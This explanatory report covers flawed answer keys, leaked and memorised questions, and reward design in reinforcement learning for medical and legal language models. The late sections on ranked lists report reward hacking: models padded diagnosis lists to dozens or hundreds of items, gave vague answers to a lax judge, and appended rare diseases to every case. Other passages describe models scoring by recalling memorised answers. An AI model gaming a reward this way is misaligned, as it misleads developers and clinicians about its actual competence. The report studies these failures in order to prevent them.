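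Some of these faults have no single correction. The physicians noted that many questions don't specify when in the patient's illness to calculate the score. The answers to other questions depend on which guideline applies. To compare the strengths of opioids, doctors convert a dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. A dose of 70 mg of methadone a day converts to 840 mg of morphine under older US guidance (70 × 12) and 329 mg under the current guidance (70 × 4.7). Ye and colleagues found that some state guidelines still reflect the old rule, so the correct answer can depend on where the patient lives as well as the year.

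The new keys were also imperfect, since they differed from the physician's answer in 13 of the 50 cases. Leading models' accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher when judged by the new keys than by the original ones.

### Training on the original and corrected keys

Ye and colleagues then used the second stage's method to relabel part of the training set. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. They rewarded one copy for matching the original keys and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

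| Test | Trained on original keys (%) | Trained on recomputed keys (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4 | 51.9 | 13.5 |
| 887 questions with recomputed keys | 62.6 | 71.4 | 8.7 |

(The last difference is 8.7 because of rounding.) Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' questions. On MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage of the recomputed keys was only about 1 point.

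The larger gap comes from questions chosen because the two sets of keys disagreed, so it overstates the benefit for an ordinary medical question. It is also a difference of only about seven questions out of 50. The gap on the 887 questions has a different weakness. The same procedure produced the training keys and the test keys, so a model that learned patterns in Gemini's answers would score well on both.

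Some of the improvement may also come from learning when to answer "unknown". About 6% of the recomputed training keys were "unknown", while none of the original keys were. The recomputed key was also "unknown" for 66 of the 887 test questions, and the copy trained on the original keys had never earned a correctness reward for that response. If it missed all 66 and the other copy got them all right, those questions alone would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Recognizing that the notes lack a needed measurement is a useful skill for a medical model, but it is different from calculating the score correctly.

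Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine combinations of training settings. The recomputed keys gave better results each time, but they tested only one size of model.

### What a wrong key does under GRPO

Suppose the key for the man with heart failure is 14 instead of 11. Of the model's eight attempts, six reach the correct answer, 11, one reaches 14, and one reaches 9. The verifier rewards only the attempt that reached 14. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The update makes the error more likely and all six correct solutions less likely.

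With the right key, each correct attempt would have received +0.58, and the attempt that reached 14 would have received −1.73. One wrong number in the dataset therefore turns a strong penalty for the mistake into the largest reward possible in a group of 8. If training continues until half the attempts give 14, those attempts still get +1 each, and the pressure toward 14 stops only when every attempt gives that answer.

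Ye and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they set the reward for a correct answer at 0.9. With those settings, the same attempts would receive about +0.79 and −0.11, which would still push the model in the same direction as before.

If no attempt reaches 14, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Researchers call such a wrong key inactive, and training on it wastes computing time. They call a wrong key active if at least one attempt matches it, in which case the model learns the error.

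The same wrong key can be active for one model and inactive for another. If a model gives the keyed error in 5% of its attempts, a group of 8 attempts has a 34% chance of including at least one match. At 1%, the chance is 8%. Wrong keys are active more often in larger groups, with chances of 56% and 15% for groups of 16.

A model is probably most likely to match a wrong key on multiple-choice questions, because when it is unsure it will sometimes pick any of the letters. On an open question, it may never give the wrong number that a faulty script produced. It is likely to match outdated keys in either format, since it has probably read many older texts that give the old answer.

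Selecting questions by pass rate therefore removes the inactive wrong keys but leaves the active ones, because their questions look like hard questions that the model occasionally solves.

### How many wrong keys can training tolerate?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that whether answer keys are correct hardly matters. According to Zhu and Kang, it reported that training entirely on wrong answers raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by up to 24 points, bringing it within 5 points of the same model's score after training on correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out reasoning patterns the model had already learned.

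Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software failed to recognize the same answer in a different form. To clean the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge to find matches. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose keys were almost certainly wrong.

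They used this cleaned set to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in mathematics. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt was still higher than before training, but rewarding the model only for putting any answer in the requested format worked about as well or better. The gains in *Spurious Rewards* were therefore real, but much of the gain that remains after cleaning seems to come from learning to format answers correctly.

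The losses grew gradually with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of error is safe. They may be right, but a developer with little expert time might reasonably accept a loss of 1.5 points. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms, including DAPO and one designed to correct for noisy rewards. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys.

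The wrong answers in these runs came from the model being trained, so they were errors it was already inclined to make. During training, it earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though most of these keys should be inactive and therefore fairly harmless. This may be because the model could learn only from accidental matches. In their groups of 16, a single match receives an advantage of +3.87, and there were no correct keys to counteract it. Inactive keys may be harmless only when mixed with enough sound questions.

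The same paper also reports results for much larger models and for errors made by people. BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each with a human-written query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang corrected a random sample of 600 training questions by hand and found errors in 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions separately. Models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a separately corrected test. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model from wrong keys, although most exam collections probably have a much lower error rate than 62%.

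Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that how well a model tolerates wrong answer keys depends on what it already knows. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, replacing varying shares of the keys with wrong ones. The Qwen models, which had seen far more mathematics in earlier training, kept improving on new mathematics and science problems despite the wrong keys. Qwen's results on graph puzzles and Llama's results on mathematics got worse once half or more of the keys were wrong.

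Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many keys were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing the keys. A developer who watched only that reward would see no sign of the errors. Rahman and colleagues found that first training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on written-out examples of reasoning partly fixed the problem. After that, the model could learn something general even from noisy rewards. Training it first on the same problems with only the final solutions written out did not help.

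These findings conflict less than they appear to. A model that already solves many of the problems can get useful rewards from the sound questions, and random errors do not all push it toward the same mistake. Errors that share a cause are more dangerous. If a script miscalculates a score in the same way for every patient, the model can learn the faulty formula and earn the reward each time. The experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a model did fairly well with 40% of its rewards reversed, is also a poor guide to the effect of wrong keys, because reversing the reward favours every incorrect answer rather than one in particular.

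Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and database queries, where an answer is usually right or wrong. The MedCalc-Bench experiment suggests that correcting keys matters in medicine too, but it covers calculations whose keys had errors introduced by models and scripts. It doesn't show how many outdated statutes or debatable diagnoses a training set can contain without harming training.

### A small verified set or a large mixed one

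Checking answer keys takes time, so developers may have to choose between a small set of verified questions and a larger, less reliable one. In the technical report on the language model *GLM-4.5* (2025), reinforcement learning on a small set of expert-verified multiple-choice science questions led to a higher score on GPQA Diamond than training on data of mixed quality.

This supports spending money on verification, but the verified questions and the test were both multiple choice, so some of the advantage could come from practising the test's format, as it did in the experiments on converting questions. A fairer comparison would use the same questions before and after correction, as Ye and colleagues did.

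### Spending expert time where it matters

If a developer has 10,000 questions and can pay experts to review 600, the experts should start with a random sample of about 100 to estimate how common faults are. Reviewing only questions that models miss would find many faults but would not provide that estimate. Zhu and Kang calculate that even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

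Software can find many unanswerable questions before an expert sees them. It can search for blank answer options, references to a missing summary, and phrases such as "is shown" in questions that have no image. Models from at least two companies can then answer every question without seeing the key. Ye and colleagues used five copies of one model, which reduces random mistakes but not the mistakes that all the copies make.

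The developer also needs 16 or so attempts from the model that is about to be trained, to see which keys are likely to be active. Together, these answers give an order of priority:

| What the models answer | Review |
|---|---|
| Strong models agree against the key, and the model to be trained sometimes matches it | Experts check these first |
| Strong models agree against the key, and the model to be trained never matches it | Keep out of training until an expert has time |
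| Strong models disagree with each other | Experts check a sample, mainly for ambiguity |
| Strong models agree with the key | Experts check a small random sample |

Someone repairing a test set should start with the questions that every model misses. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit, the key was wrong for 17% of the questions that all twelve models missed, compared with 1% of those on which the leading models disagreed. In training, many of the keys to questions that every model misses would be inactive, so it is more urgent to fix wrong keys that the model can match.

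Experts should answer each question before they see the key, as most of the physicians did for MedCalc-Bench, because a plausible key can influence their judgement. They can then read the key and the best argument for it. If an expert still rejects the key, a second expert answers the question independently. When both agree on a new answer, the developer corrects the key. If they reasonably disagree, the question needs a different kind of reward.

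Each confirmed error should prompt a search for others with the same cause. If a faulty script made one score wrong, correcting the script can repair every question that uses it. When a physician's answer exposed a systematic mistake in their new keys, Ye and colleagues revised the answers to other questions about the same score. In law, an amendment to one section of a statute could make dozens of keys outdated, so each key needs a record of its source and the date of the law it applies.

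Corrected collections also need version numbers and a list of changes. Revised versions of MedCalc-Bench began to appear in November 2025, but many researchers still use the original. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench scores that Anthropic published in January 2026, they got much closer to those scores with the original answer keys than with a revised set.

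## Preventing leaked and memorized answers

A correct answer key is of little use if the model can get the answer without doing the task. When the question gives the answer away, or the model memorized it in earlier training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for using that shortcut.

### Cases written after the diagnosis

Suppose a 36-year-old woman turns out to have Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. A question writer works from the summary that the hospital wrote when she went home and produces this:

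> A 36-year-old woman with thyroid disease has had months of tiredness, weight loss and salt cravings. The creases of her palms are dark. Her blood pressure is low but rises after treatment with hydrocortisone. What is the most likely diagnosis?

The question never names the disease, but hydrocortisone replaces the missing hormone, and her doctors gave it because they already suspected the answer. The salt cravings are a subtler leak. They were real, but nobody asked about them until the blood tests pointed to her adrenal glands. The summary also left out everything that had pointed elsewhere. A repaired version uses only what the doctor knew in the first hour or two:

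> A 36-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after two days of vomiting and dizziness. Her son had a stomach bug last week. She takes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her pulse is 112, her blood pressure is 88/50 and her skin is tanned. Blood tests show low sodium, high potassium, low glucose and normal kidney function. What underlying disease best explains these findings?

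The question is still solvable because vomiting usually lowers potassium. But the model now has to identify the potassium level as a clue and not accept the son's stomach bug as the explanation.

A question can also give away its answer by paraphrasing it. "Tests show that her adrenal glands make too little cortisol. What disease does she have?" only requires naming the condition it describes. A filter that searches for "Addison's" would let through both this question and the first one.

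Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier such rewriting makes a case. They took 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and prepared several versions of each. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose the diagnosis from 50 disease groups.

| What the models read | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with diagnosis terms deleted (%) |
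|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival | 25.4 | 21.4 |
| Summary written by a language model | 39.7 | 36.1 |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3 | 41.7 |

The model-written summaries had already passed a filter that rejected any summary stating the diagnosis. Deleting the remaining diagnosis terms lowered every score but left the gaps unchanged. Writing style doesn't explain the gaps either, since rewriting the arrival information as a narrative added only 1.5 points. The gaps reappeared, slightly smaller, in 1,091 other patients.

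Some of the difference comes from missing information rather than hindsight. MIMIC-IV doesn't record what patients told the emergency doctor, so the reconstruction lacks some information that a real doctor would have had. For example, one of the most revealing words was "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding), which a patient could well have reported on arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The gap also depends on the prompt. With different instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model gained 10 points instead of 15 from the summaries, and 7 instead of 21 from the discharge histories.

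Developers can block the most obvious leaks when they write the prompt. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), which turns published case reports into diagnostic questions, has a model put the information available before the diagnosis in one section and the reasoning and diagnosis in others. The prompt also forbids inventing facts. These instructions should keep the hydrocortisone out of the question, but if the report's author left out the son's stomach bug, they can't restore that detail. For that, the developer needs notes written at the time, such as the triage record.

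Removing too much information can also make a question impossible to answer. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to separate what the test-taker sees from what only the question writer knows, then check that the visible facts were enough to work out the answer. This check and another against the original report rejected 223 of 2,092 question sets before any physician saw them.

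### Judgments that anticipate the ruling

Court judgments have the same problem, because the judge writes the account of the facts after deciding the case. A question taken from an employment judgment might read:

> Ms Khan's employer dismissed her for repeated lateness. It failed to look into her explanation and gave her no real chance to respond. Did her claim of unfair dismissal succeed?

"Failed to" and "no real chance" are the tribunal's criticisms of the employer, so the answer is plainly yes. A repaired version gives each side's account:

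> Ms Khan's employer dismissed her after she arrived late eleven times in three months. She says she told her manager that a new medicine made her oversleep. The manager says she never mentioned it, and his notes of their only meeting, which lasted ten minutes, do not refer to it. Did her claim of unfair dismissal succeed?

Removing the leak may make the question impossible to answer, because the answer could depend on whom the tribunal believed. As *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains, a judge determines the facts from the evidence and then applies the law to them, and the facts usually aren't settled until the judgment. The developer therefore has to choose between asking a model to forecast the outcome and asking it to apply the law. A forecasting question should contain only the claims and evidence available before the hearing. A question about applying the law can state what the tribunal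 found, in neutral words such as "the manager did not ask about the medicine", but a good score on it doesn't show that a model can predict cases.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) looked for these leaks in 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal. A language model had summarized the claims with instructions to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers still found leaks in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%).

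A language model then went through 5,000 three-word phrases from the texts and flagged 200 as revealing, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". A simple classifier trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the full summaries.

Removing the 200 phrases before training hardly reduced performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments contain useful information besides the leaks, and that developers should audit the judgments for leaks rather than abandon them. They may be right, but the classifier could also have been using leaks that the audit missed. On a sample of 30 phrases, the model that flagged them agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

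### Exam banks and overlap filters

Even a question that doesn't reveal its answer can be useless if the model has already been trained on it. Exam banks, case reports and many court judgments are public, so models have probably been trained on many of them, often with the answers. Test questions in the training data inflate the test score. If the reinforcement learning questions were in the model's earlier training data, the model can earn rewards by reproducing memorized answers. Developers mostly check for the first problem.

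The usual check is an overlap filter, which searches for text that the training set shares with the test questions. Chen and colleagues, who converted 40,000 exam questions to open form, removed anything that shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question. They took this rule from Google's Med-PaLM 2 project. A program can apply it quickly by listing every run of 64 characters in the test questions and searching the training set for them.

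The rule catches copies but misses rewordings. "A 34-year-old woman comes to the physician because of a 3-day history of fever and flank pain" and "For three days, a woman aged 34 has had a fever and pain in her side" describe the same patient, but the longest run they share is 11 characters. The stock question "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?" is 71 characters long, so the rule, applied literally, would delete any training question that ends with it if a test question does too. A shorter limit would catch more rewordings but also delete more unrelated questions.

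Converting questions to another format makes the filter even weaker. Chen and colleagues trained a model on rewritten questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, then tested it on other parts of the same two collections. If an exam bank contains two near-copies of a question and one is rewritten, the two no longer share much text but still test the same fact. Nananukul and Kejriwal found such near-copies in MedBullets, where ten pairs among the 303 questions they used had identical stems. A developer should therefore run the search on the original questions and record which original each new question came from.

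### When training rewards recall

Under GRPO, a question has no effect when the model recalls the answer in every attempt, but it does affect training when the model recalls the answer in only some. If the model recalls the answer in 2 of 8 attempts and reasons its way to a wrong answer in the other 6, the update makes recall more likely and reasoning less likely. A filter based only on pass rates would keep this question.

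The best evidence of memorization comes from mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* reported large gains for Qwen2.5 models trained with random or wrong rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word and how often they still gave the correct answer.

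| Model | Test | Rest of problem reproduced (%) | Correct answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, a newer test | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, a newer test | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B, the general model used in many of the medical experiments, reproduced 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

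Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. Long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of memorization. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also only brought the model up to the score it already achieved without the standard chat formatting.

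Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards can help a model recall memorized answers because GRPO limits how far one update can go. Averaged over random rewards, the limit pulls a token's probability back once it has moved more than 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the upward and downward pulls roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so the limit only pulls it back up after a fall. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write, which on a memorized problem is the answer.

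*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to the recorded MATH-500 answers but got worse at predicting the full text, including the question. Adjusting certain neurons in the middle layers could increase or reduce the model's use of memorized answers. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of having memorized the tests, but Llama and OLMo models did not.

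Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. In one set of 16 runs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that started at 13.5% gained 13.7 points on average, and the best run reached 57%. Another experiment replaced the questions with meaningless text. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but accuracy never passed 23% without that instruction. The training seems to have made the model use skills it already had.

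A higher score on a public test after training could therefore come from better reasoning, better use of existing skills or better recall. No published study appears to have run the same experiment in medicine or law, though it would be fairly easy to do. A developer could train a model on MedQA with random rewards, then test it on old exam questions and on cases published after the model's training data ends. If scores rose only on the old questions, recall would be the likely cause. For medical calculations, a program could generate new patient cases as easily as Wu and colleagues generated sums.

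### What models remember of medical exams

Nananukul and Kejriwal, who found wrong answer keys in medical exams, also tested how much of these exams current models have memorized. They showed twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions and asked them to write each question. Another model judged whether each reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. The success rate ranged from 9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 27% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

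Further checks suggest that memory explains little of this. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions twice. Both reviews found that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and that none contained a distinctive detail of the original. The lack of distinctive details is weaker evidence because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details. The difference in accuracy also disappeared when models were compared on the same question, because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

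A more direct test gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked them to write the rest. Some prompts named the exam, which should help a model that remembers the text, but the average overlap with the original was almost the same with the name (22.4 out of 100) as without it (22.3). Only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word when the prompt named the exam, and only 4 when it didn't.

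That is reassuring compared with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6% on MATH-500. But none of the twelve models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which much of the small-scale medical research uses, so those models need their own test. A model could also have learned to associate certain findings with a certain answer without memorizing any of the wording.

The reconstructions also show how little text two questions on the same point can share. On average, the successful ones contained 18.5% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more. Of roughly 5,600 successes, only two shared a run of 13 words with the original. The reconstructions were short by design, so ordinary rewordings would share more. Comparing meanings with embeddings worked better than counting shared words, but it scored a successful reconstruction above a failed one only 73% of the time.

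### Medicine that nobody could have memorized

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) ruled out memorized answers in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the outline into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions from them, which they also translated into French. Models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 63.8%. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what random guessing would give.

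The models can't have memorized facts about an organ that doesn't exist, so clues in the questions must account for most of the 39 points above chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full question and 46.5% with the options alone, so clues in the options could explain about half of its margin over chance. The rest came from the question stem. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes assumed that the invented diseases behaved like real ones, and sometimes chose an option because it was the most specific.

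A new question can evidently still give away its answer. But these results don't show that models pass real exams this way, because language models wrote the questions and may phrase correct answers in ways that other language models recognize and physicians don't.

Practice on exam questions may also teach exam technique. Two 7-billion-parameter models were given extra medical training, one of them only on multiple-choice questions. Both did better than their base model on the English Glianorex questions, although they had learned nothing about the Glianorex. They had no such advantage on the French questions.

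### Questions newer than the model

Another way to check for memorized answers is to compare a model's scores on cases published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. In Wang and colleagues' *LiveClin*, a set of questions based on recent case reports, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases after their cutoff than on the full set, but the largest drop was 3.99%. The full set includes the later cases, so the gap between earlier and later cases is somewhat larger than that.

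In clinical genetics, *CGBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's precision on one task fell from 0.393 to 0.267 after the cutoff, but the uncertainty on the second figure (±0.114) is nearly as large as the drop.

None of these comparisons measures memory alone. Newer cases may involve drugs or guidelines that the model has never read about, or they may be harder. Adding a model with a much later cutoff would help, because if it also does worse on the newer cases, memory is not the main reason.

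### Checks in order of cost

1. **Stem-only completion.** The developer gives the model the first 60% of each stem, without the options, and compares its continuation with the original. This needs no expert and takes little computing time. The model should be the one about to be trained, and a set of questions that it can't have seen provides a baseline. Frequent word-for-word completions are a good reason to drop a collection, but their absence doesn't prove that the questions are new to the model.

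2. **Overlap search.** A program compares the original training questions with every test question, ignoring stock phrases. A second search by meaning finds possible rewordings, but someone has to read the matches, which is where most of the cost lies.

3. **Paraphrase tests.** A model rewords each question without changing its meaning, and the developer checks whether accuracy falls. Griot and colleagues describe a study in which swapping brand and generic drug names lowered scores by up to 10%, although some models may simply not have known both names. Changing a fact that matters is a stronger test. If the man with heart failure stays in hospital for eight days instead of four, his LACE score rises from 11 to 12, and a model that still answers 11 may be reciting. An expert has to confirm each new answer unless a program can calculate it.

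4. **Newly written items.** Experts write or review questions based on material from after the model's cutoff. Physicians spent about 1,772 hours reviewing the *LiveClin* questions, at a cost of about $42,000, or $23 for each case they approved. The developer should also try the new questions with the stem hidden, since the Glianorex questions were new too. The questions have to stay private, and a model with a later cutoff will need a fresh set if their source material is public.

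## Rewarding answers when experts disagree or the evidence is uncertain

Even a new question with no leaks can have an answer key that is more definite than the evidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose the findings make appendicitis 60% likely and a kidney stone 40% likely. Out of 100 patients with exactly these findings, the answer key would be appendicitis for about 60 and kidney stone for about 40.

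Suppose 60% of cases are appendicitis and 40% are kidney stones. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model that always answers "appendicitis" earns 0.6 on average, while one that names each condition as often as it occurs earns only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). Adding "but it could be a kidney stone" to the answer "appendicitis" earns nothing extra, and a verifier that rejects hedged answers would give that response 0.

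GRPO pushes the model towards always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that, among patients with similar symptoms, the answer key says appendicitis for 60% and kidney stone for 40%, and that 5 of the model's 8 attempts say appendicitis and 3 say kidney stone. When the key is appendicitis, the appendicitis attempts get an advantage of +0.77 and the kidney stone attempts get −1.29. When the key is kidney stone, the signs flip. Averaged over many such patients, an appendicitis attempt gets +0.15 and a kidney stone attempt gets −0.26, so the model drifts towards saying appendicitis every time. Sampling it eight times to estimate its uncertainty will then give the same answer eight times, even though that answer is wrong for 40% of these patients.

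Appendicitis is still the best single guess, but a surgeon who knows the odds are 60 to 40 will probably order a scan before operating. This reward doesn't train the model to report those odds.

### Ranked lists

One alternative is to let the model list several diagnoses in order and score the list by reciprocal rank. If the correct diagnosis is in position r, the reward is 1/r, and if it is missing, the reward is 0. Suppose appendicitis has a probability of 0.6 and kidney stone 0.4. "Appendicitis, then kidney stone" earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for appendicitis alone and 0.7 for the two in reverse order. However, this score doesn't penalize extra items, so a model can add 50 more diseases to the end of the list without losing any reward.

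In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open versions of MedQA and MedMCQA questions. They tried three rewards for answers given as lists. A language model graded the test answers.

| Reward | Items per list | Lists containing the answer (%) | Average reciprocal rank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.4 | 40.0 | 33.1 |
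| Answer anywhere in the list | 5.9 | 56.6 | 40.3 |
| Reciprocal rank, matching strings | 17.0 | 61.6 | 44.9 |
| Reciprocal rank, with a model judging matches | 4.5 | 60.9 | 48.7 |

The last two models found the answer about equally often, but one needed 17.0 items and the other 4.5. String matching probably encourages long lists because each alternative name for a disease is another chance to match the key's exact wording. A judge that recognizes synonyms removes that incentive, but it has to be careful. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the model learned to give vague or grouped answers, and its average reciprocal rank fell to 26.2%.

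Some other models did much worse with string matching. Qwen2.5-3B and two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models ended up averaging more than 700 items per list, apparently because they repeated themselves and failed to stop.

The obvious fix is to charge for length. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \lambda(L-1))$$

where L is the number of items and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, "appendicitis, then kidney stone" earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is less than the 0.6 for appendicitis alone. The penalty has removed the reason for using a list.

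In general, if the first diagnosis has probability p₁ and the second p₂, adding the second raises the expected reward only when p₂ is greater than 2λp₁/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, the second must be at least 22% as likely as the first. With λ = 0.3, it must be 86% as likely, and when λ is 1/3 or more, adding it never raises the expected reward. The experiments fit this fairly well. Lists averaged 4.7 items without a penalty, 1.5 with λ = 0.1, 1.2 with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 with λ = 0.5. As λ rose through these values, the share of lists containing the answer fell from 55.0% to 36.0%, 28.6% and 26.0%.

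Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built the length penalty into the ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 pathology cases. If the correct diagnosis is in position i of a list of n, the reward is

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The setting τ controls how quickly the reward drops from one position to the next. At τ = 0.8, which they used when a case had no test results, a two-item list earns 0.78 if the first item is right and 0.22 if the second is. For the patient with abdominal pain, the list earns 0.56 on average, again less than 0.6.

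With any setting, the rewards for the different positions add up to 1, so a list's average reward is a weighted average of the probabilities of its diagnoses and can't exceed the probability of the most likely one. The formula alone therefore favours a single answer, although Hua and colleagues wanted a concise list of candidates. They also gave a bonus of 0.1 for proposing tests that would distinguish between the listed diagnoses. If a one-item list can't earn that bonus, the bonus more than offsets the 0.04 lost by adding the kidney stone.

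Models still exploited the reward by adding rare diseases to every case. GRPO's scaling may have contributed, because if seven attempts miss a rare disease and the eighth lists it last, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 no matter how small its reward is. The researchers introduced a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that contradicted the case, such as a disease the patient's sex rules out, and for diagnoses so vague that they also matched conditions the original doctors had considered and rejected.

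### Stated probabilities

A ranked list doesn't show whether the first diagnosis is slightly or overwhelmingly more likely than the second. For that, the model has to state a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

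$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

If "appendicitis" has a 60% chance of being right and the model answers it with 60% confidence, the model earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. It would average 0.20 with 100% confidence and 0.35 with 50%. The average reward is always highest when the model's confidence equals the true probability p, and that average is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the most likely answer. Answering "kidney stone", which has a 40% chance of being right, with 40% confidence would average only 0.16.

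The term for correctness is essential because, with the squared penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by naming a disease the patient obviously doesn't have and stating a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty, also common for scoring forecasts, is so large for uncertain answers that "appendicitis" at 60% would average −0.07, less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

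Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, so 0 is perfect. The last two columns show averages over six other tests, including mathematics, trivia and GPQA.

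| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Giving the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR's advantage over a separate confidence model is small, and its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still too large for a doctor to safely treat its confidences as probabilities.

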